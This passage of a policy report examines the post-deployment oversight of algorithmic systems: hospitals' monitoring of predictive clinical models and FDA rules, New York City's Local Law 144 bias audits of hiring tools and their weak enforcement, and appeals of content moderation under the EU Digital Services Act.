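The simplest alternative is to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and see what happens to them. This gives accurate figures, but it becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Another option is to track death rates instead of the model's accuracy. Death rates can fail to fall because doctors ignore a good model, or fall because of the season, so they are weak evidence about the model itself.

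### Which hospitals test their models

In the 2024 edition of the American Hospital Association (AHA)'s annual technology survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their patient records (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of these hospitals, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

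The shares are lower for hospitals that did this for most or all of their models:

| Hospitals using predictive models | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
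| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Testing had become more common since 2023, when 63% of hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Whether a hospital tests its models depends less on its size than on whether it belongs to a larger organisation, probably because a hospital system can employ one team to test models for all its hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that in the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test their models.

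Hospitals that build their own models also test them more often, because both jobs need similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A small hospital that uses the model its records supplier offers is therefore less likely to discover that it doesn't suit its patients.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, usually through the head of information technology, and a single test several years ago could count as an evaluation. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The survey did not ask what hospitals did when a model failed a test.

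### Stanford's monitoring programme

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care, a university health system in California, has a plan for handling problems with each model. The plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the figures change and what they should do.

The plans cover three kinds of fault. System integrity faults occur when the software stops running or receives the wrong data; Allegheny's false zeros would be an example. Performance faults occur when predictions become less accurate as medical practice changes. Impact faults occur when doctors and patients no longer benefit, which can happen even if the model is accurate.

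A review of impact led Stanford to change how staff used a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, some measures of how staff followed up the model's results had fallen short of their targets. After the change, more of the patients received a proper examination. Good results from a trial also led Stanford to expand its use of software that identifies patients who might benefit from hospice care.

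Keyes and colleagues also use monitoring to decide which models to retire. Hospitals sometimes withdraw tools for reasons other than a measured fault. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* that Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, gave up its separate AI pilots in 2025 partly because Epic seemed likely to offer the same functions.

Monitoring needs people who understand both medicine and data. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some health systems make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but that most systems lack the staff or money to monitor comprehensively. Sharing the job can also leave nobody in charge, so Stanford's rule that each plan must specify who acts is a sensible precaution. In the AHA survey, 74% of hospitals named several people or committees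 as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four.

Checking models takes a lot of work, even for a rich institution. Stanford spent 115 hours over eight to ten months checking just two models for fairness and reliability, Scientific American reports. At that rate, a hospital with 30 models would need about 1,700 hours for one round of checks, nearly a year's work for one person. The delay may be worse than the labour, since a faulty model could mislead staff for most of a year while the audit continued. Hospitals may also fail to budget for the work, because economic studies of medical AI often leave out the cost of monitoring and retraining, according to *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*.

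### Who can correct a faulty model

The hospital can act fastest. It can raise or lower the alert threshold, silence repeat alerts, change who responds to alerts or switch the model off. It cannot rewrite a proprietary model, so the vendor has to fix any fault in the design. Epic redesigned its model, but each hospital still had to install the new version.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports doctors' decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations instead of directing treatment, and must let professionals independently review the reasons for those recommendations.

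Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff does not qualify for the exemption, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The FDA considers such an alert a specific diagnosis or directive, and a doctor who must act urgently has too little time to review the reasons for the alert. It also warns of automation bias, because people rely more on a computer's suggestion when they are in a hurry. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against some software that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

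The FDA's description fits what Epic's model does. But the guidance only explains how the agency interprets the law, and is not binding. A hospital cannot infer from it that the FDA has examined the product on its wards.

Manufacturers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a product may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals must report such deaths. The FDA can order a recall in serious cases. These rules work less well for a missed alert than for a broken pump. When a patient dies of sepsis and the software gave no warning, the death looks like the result of the disease, and staff may not think to report the software. To find a pattern of missed cases, someone has to compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did.

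Few manufacturers promise to make such comparisons. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. The AHA says that device rules do not yet fully account for bias and drift. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that review before release is not enough for AI devices whose unpredictable outputs appear only in use, and proposes low-cost surveillance of those devices.

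American law is more developed on changes to a model. Manufacturers of AI devices can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could suit a model that each hospital retrains on its own patients' data, because the FDA could approve the method of retraining and the tests instead of hundreds of local versions. Manufacturers can then correct a fault more quickly once somebody has found it, but a change outside the plan may still need a new application.

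None of these measures provides redress. A hospital could repeat the Michigan analysis, find the patients whom the model missed and staff treated late, and tell them or their families, but the device rules do not require it to. A family that sued would also have to show that an earlier alert would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome, which is hard to prove for a disease that doctors often miss without software.

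## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use some hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. American hospitals, by contrast, largely decide for themselves whether to test a predictive model on their own patients.

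The annual audit is a compulsory form of system monitoring. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) provides outside supervision by checking that employers comply. Researchers have examined the audits, and state auditors have examined the department.

### What employers must do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. The job must be attached to an office in the city, but the employee may work from home. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law applies to early screening as well as the final choice. It does not apply to searching a database for people to invite, because they have not applied yet.

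The duty falls on the employer, although most employers rent their software from a vendor. The bias auditor must not work for either company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. DCWP does not license or approve auditors.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

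In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law.

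Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can hide a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so both groups have a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chances of an interview are a third of men's.

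The employer must post a summary online with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using a tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool assesses. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but an employer has to offer an alternative to the tool only if another law requires it, for example because a candidate has a disability.

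Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether each system, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the top fine for one violation that continues every day.

None of these fines depends on what the audit finds. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Local Law 144 also gives rejected applicants no redress. Discrimination laws still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, handles complaints under the city's discrimination law.

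### How human judgement can remove the duty

The law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer:

- relies on its score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. So two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters have more influence.

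A tool's score can influence hiring more than its assigned weight suggests. An employer might base 30% of an applicant's total mark on the score, 35% on experience and 35% on education. The tool would probably fall outside the law because its score counts for less than either of the other factors. But if most applicants have similar degrees and careers, nearly all the difference between their totals comes from the score. A tool can also have a strong influence when a recruiter makes the final choice. In the University of Washington experiment, people were free to ignore the recommendations but mostly followed them, even when the bias was severe.

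British law has a similar gap, since it withdraws some safeguards when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. In New York, a person's involvement can also remove the requirement for an audit, which may be an outsider's only chance to learn that the tool is biased.

DCWP published two drafts of the definition, in September and December 2022, and held a public hearing on each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments, which found that industry lobbying shaped the outcome.

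### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students at Cornell University to search for audits as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the team had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

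The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit online may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Less innocently, it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result.

Outsiders cannot tell these employers apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

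The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that level. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because applicants can use them as evidence in discrimination suits, which can cost much more than the fine. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, although it may have stopped using the tool.

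Some employers avoided the problem by giving up the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found this happening even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools, but not for jobs in New York. Giving up a tool protects applicants from any bias in it, but they may then be judged by recruiters whose own bias nobody has to audit.

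### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

Low ratios were more common in this collection, where 53% of the audits reported at least one below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with Wright and colleagues' nine in 386, because an audit that reports a dozen ratios has a dozen chances to include a low one. The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women overall.

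Missing data make even these results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and DCWP does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the unknown applicants could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selects *s* of them, and *x* applicants have not stated their group. The group's true selection rate must then satisfy

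s ÷ (a + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the women's true selection rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 150 = 27% or as high as 90 ÷ 150 = 60%. The men's rate was 50%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere between 0.53 and 1.2.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share would be 28%.

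The rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. A percentage is the wrong cut-off, because ratios are unreliable when a group has few people in it, whatever its share of the data. An audit of a million applicants could leave out a group of 19,000, while an audit of 200 applicants would have to report a ratio for a group of five.

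An employer's audit may also contain very little information about that employer. Companies that use the same tool can pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, and a company using the tool for the first time doesn't have to contribute any. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit on its website.

Employers with too little real data can use invented test data, for which DCWP has set no standards. About 16% of the reports used such data. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the tool would score real people.

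Comparing one year with the next is difficult too. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, and some employers or auditors overwrote the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep a public archive. An archive would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching, but an employer could still avoid registering by claiming that its tool falls outside the definition.

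### The State Comptroller's audit of the department

On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement system "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a more detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

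DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers published the results. Nobody has fully investigated these, so some may turn out to be lawful. If all 17 are real and include the one DCWP found, DCWP caught about 6% of them.

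DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, which listed employers that had posted audits. Its review, however thorough, could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The state auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. Many went to other agencies, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report.

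DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The small number of complaints is weak support for that view, because an employer that ignores the law also makes complaints less likely. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool.

### Staffing, expertise and reliance on complaints

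DCWP said that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. Its commissioner at the time had already told a city council committee that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Limited resources and limited expertise are different problems, and neither explains all the failures the state auditors found. The table gives the most likely main cause of each.

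| Failure | Most likely main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| DCWP did not track when annual audits were due | Staffing | More investigators and a central register |
| It missed most of the potential violations in 32 companies' audits | Expertise | Technical help and a standard checklist |
| It had almost no way to find employers that published nothing | Reliance on complaints | Inspections that do not need a complaint |
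| Hotline calls went to the wrong place | Poor instructions and training | Clear guidance for call handlers |
| Outsiders could not tell which employers needed an audit | The legal definition | Less discretion for employers |

A staff shortage does not explain the second failure well, because DCWP did review the 32 companies. Its lack of expertise was also partly avoidable. DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook and could have asked for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised it on the rules. According to DLA Piper, DCWP neither used the workbook nor consulted the office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

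Sources disagree about whether DCWP had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues believed that the law did not let it investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. If the auditors are right, relying on complaints was a policy that DCWP could have changed, at least on a small scale.

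DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, more technical advice and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also refused to investigate every potential violation the state auditors had found, although it might review some. An employer that publishes nothing would therefore run little risk unless somebody complained.

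### A larger department with the same law

DCWP has gained money and staff under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026. In May, its new commissioner presented a proposed annual budget of about $78.5 million (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The department then had 409 employees and permission for 561, its highest number ever. The mayor's plan adds 181 posts by the 2029 fiscal year. Levine did not mention Local Law 144 and said the first new posts would go towards implementing major new laws.

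The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for its delivery workers and will support enforcement of wage laws, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Analysts who can reconstruct thousands of workers' pay could probably check impact ratios too, if the department assigned them to do so. Extra staff and analysts would address a weakness that the EU's national authorities may share, but would not change which tools the law covers.

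Two publications suggest that hiring tools may receive more attention. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A month later, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigated.

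The law seems not to have changed. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no amendment to the rules. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but does not change the duty to audit. A separate council bill would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, Hoodline reports. A portal could prevent misdirected calls, but applicants would still need to know that an employer had used a tool.

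No public record of a fine under Local Law 144 had been found by early December 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025. The state auditors described such actions as rare and found that DCWP had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems.

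## Online moderation and appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's post, product listing or account, and to file the explanation in a public database. The European Commission, which runs the database, reports that 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion explanations in about six months to September 2026, or roughly 21 million a day. The platforms labelled 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

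At that scale, people can check only a small fraction of decisions before they take effect. The DSA relies on users to challenge mistakes afterwards. It also places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, partly to uncover faults that individual complaints would not reveal.

### Software, moderators and conflicting figures

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software made 81% of these removals. The automated share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct, and 11% for violence and incitement. Software can easily match copies of known spam, but whether a remark is a threat may depend on who is talking to whom.

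People are more involved when somebody reports illegal content. Facebook received about 654,000 such notices in the same period, and its staff reviewed all of them except duplicates, which got the same decision as the original. The median time to act was 9.2 hours, and about 19% of the notices led Facebook to remove the content or block it in a country. Notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators recognise as experts in illegal content, succeeded 79% of the time. The 79% figure excludes 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal or restriction.

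TikTok and Meta are employing fewer moderators. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta's total fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. These totals do not show how many people handle appeals.

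The numbers of moderators for each language are hard to interpret, because someone who speaks three languages may be counted three times. Meta lists all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% work exclusively in it. X listed more English speakers than moderators in total. These examples come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compared the database with eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

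The platforms' reports and the database should describe the same decisions, but they often conflict. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, while the database contained 170,000. X reported 21 million and submitted none to the database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but did not label a single decision in the database as fully automated. The Commission's figure of 43% therefore reflects how platforms labelled their decisions, and the true share could be quite different.

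### One photograph, from removal to restoration

In 2025 Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, even though the photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case, which illustrates the appeal routes the DSA offers.

When a platform removes a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission, the statement must cite the law or platform rule the post supposedly broke. It must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. Nearly all disputes concern the platforms' own rules, because 99% of moderation decisions enforce those rules rather than the law.

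The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and does not allow the platform to make them by automation alone. But it does not specify how much work staff must do on each complaint, so they could still do the rubber-stamping that Green warns about.

A reviewer also needs the right information. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their complaints or attach evidence. A photographer using that complaint system could not have pointed out the blurring.

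Users can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays little or nothing. The body's decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. In December 2025 the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin. It examined the picture and recommended that Meta restore it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

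If Meta had refused, the photographer could have gone to court, which can issue a binding order, but few people will sue over one photograph. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) say in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a well-reasoned decision from a dispute body can at least help people judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile.

### Dispute bodies without the disputed posts

By June 2026, regulators in eight countries had certified nine dispute bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could accept about half of them. It took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

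| Type of dispute | Disputes accepted | Decisions after seeing the content | Decisions against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a reported post online | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The centre made more than 10,000 decisions, but saw the content in fewer than 3,000 of those cases. In the others the platform had not sent it, so the centre decided for the user by default. A default decision is of little use to someone who has lost an account, because the platform has no binding duty to restore it and nobody independent has examined whether the suspension was justified.

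Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content. In October 2025, YouTube also objected that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards and had criticised it without reviewing all the disputed content, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube was right that a default decision does not prove a moderation error, but the centre could not review content it had not received. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content.

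Platforms differ widely in how often they carry out the decisions. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, the final outcome matched the body's conclusion in 65% of cases overall, but in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. The share of people who got the result they wanted was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. The figures come from Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, and co-authors who work for a company that sells moderation software. They therefore have an interest in wider use of the system, but their figures are the most detailed available on compliance.

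Appeals Centre Europe often does not learn whether platforms have carried out its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and knew of only a handful that had been carried out. Tar (2026) reports in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* that the Commission has ordered a study of the dispute bodies, covering data-sharing and the enforcement of their decisions.

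### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Most appeals never reach a dispute body. In two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is a lot of redress, but it does not mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong.

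Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal against 30 of the removals (3%), and 12 of those appeals (40%) succeed. If every appeal is decided correctly, 12 removals were wrong and 18 were right. Nobody has checked the other 970. The table shows how much the total number of wrong removals depends on them.

| Errors among the 970 untested removals | Wrong removals in total | True error rate | Reversal rate |
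|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 1% | About 22 | 2.2% | 40% |
| 10% | 109 | 10.9% | 40% |
| 40% | 400 | 40% | 40% |

The true error rate is probably below the reversal rate in most cases, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some people with good grounds also don't complete an appeal, because they don't know about the complaint system or give up halfway through. Reviewing a random sample of the untested removals, like the one in the earlier example of a million decisions, would give a much better estimate.

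The untested share may be even larger. At the pace recently recorded in the database, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, so 165 million appeals would cover only about 1% of them. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and the database is incomplete.

A reversal rate can also fall because the complaint system has improved. If a simpler form raised the number of appeals from 30 to 100 and the number that succeeded from 12 to 25, the reversal rate would drop from 40% to 25%, even though the platform would be correcting about twice as many errors. A regulator that rewarded low reversal rates could therefore encourage platforms to keep their complaint forms difficult to use.

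Default decisions, by contrast, inflate the rate. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it reviewed, and including its default decisions would raise that figure to 88%. User Rights' headline figure of 84% includes default decisions. In cases where it carried out a full legal review, the figure was 72%.

Large platforms have to publish their own estimates of how well their automated systems work, but these need careful reading too. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, but almost all posts are harmless, so software that removed nothing would score nearly as well. The Facebook software's precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, was 96%. If that rate applied to the 19.3 million automated removals in the first half of 2025, about 770,000 of them were wrong. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it caught, was 52%.

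YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content. Either its software misses nearly all the content that breaks the rules, or YouTube measured something different from the other platforms. Platforms are supposed to give these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help show where moderation is weak. Only Facebook and Instagram did so among the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined.

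### Appeals as a source of leads

Appeals can still help platforms monitor their systems, because a cluster of successful ones can show where to look for errors. Appeals Centre Europe rejected 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, compared with 43% under their rules on harassment and bullying. A platform could then check a random sample of its own removals under the restricted goods rules. If the sample confirmed the problem, the platform could adjust its software and search the rest of those removals for posts to restore.

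Disputes about posts that platforms left online can also reveal missed violations. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities. The centre decided that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platform's rules. Most were in Slovak, and had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. Because digiQ chose which posts to submit, the 84% is not an error rate for Slovak moderation, but it gives platforms a good reason to measure that rate.

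Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could also use the dispute bodies' reasoning to retrain moderators and clarify their policies. Platforms that do not send these bodies the disputed content lose most of this benefit, because a default decision contains no judgement about the post.

### Harm that nobody can appeal

Some faults produce no decision for a user to challenge. If a recommendation system keeps showing a 14-year-old videos about extreme dieting, the platform has removed nothing, so it sends no statement of reasons. The child may not realise that anything is wrong, and each video may be acceptable on its own.

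The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks that their design and algorithms create, such as risks to children's wellbeing, fundamental rights and elections. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor checks each year whether the platform has met its duties. If the auditor finds shortcomings, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or justify doing something else. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason not to be too demanding.

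Researchers provide a check that the platform does not pay for. The DSA gives them access to public data, and those approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. The database of moderation decisions cannot replace this access because it does not link decisions to posts. A researcher can use it to count removals for hate speech, but not to read the posts and judge whether the platform was right.

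Researchers have been slow to get access to platforms' data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). X promised improvements only after the Commission had ruled that it was breaking the law. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

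The Commission can also investigate a platform itself and, unlike New York's department, does not depend on complaints to find a case. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into the effects of Facebook and Instagram on children. On 10 July 2026 it reached the provisional view that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Its evidence, which individual appeals could not have produced, included Meta's own risk assessments, internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction (European Commission, 2026).

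The investigation took nearly 26 months to reach this stage, and the Commission was still examining whether recommendations lead children into "rabbit holes" of harmful content. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and impose further penalties until the company complies (European Commission, 2026). The Commission has already fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, and later accepted its action plan (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026).

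### Meta's complaint system, 2024 to 2026

A separate investigation of Meta, which the Commission opened on 30 April 2024, has led to a remedy. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta's European headquarters, passed on dozens of user complaints. On 24 October 2025 the Commission published provisional findings that reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram was so laborious that many people gave up, and that people appealing against a moderation decision could not explain why they disagreed.

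Meta denied breaking the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Meta said it had changed its reporting and appeal tools since the DSA took effect and was confident that they complied. It still offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out, until the end of March 2027, which is 35 months after the investigation began.

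The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts that urge them to consult a lawyer first. People who appeal will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files. A photographer could then explain that a picture met the rule on nudity, and the owner of a suspended page could prove that it was theirs.

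These changes improve the information that reviewers receive, but they do not ensure that anyone uses it well. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). Her organisation documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, and account holders told it that their attempts to get redress under the DSA had mostly failed.

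HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, had found similar problems across the industry. It tested large platforms' reporting, complaint and dispute procedures between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. Both groups work mainly with people who have had bad experiences, so their cases cannot show how common such experiences are.

The Commission regards the agreement as a success because it changes how the platforms work. It obtained those changes by accepting commitments, without a long legal fight over a fine, but it never made a final ruling on whether Meta had broken the law. It told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. As of early December 2026, it had no open proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint procedures.

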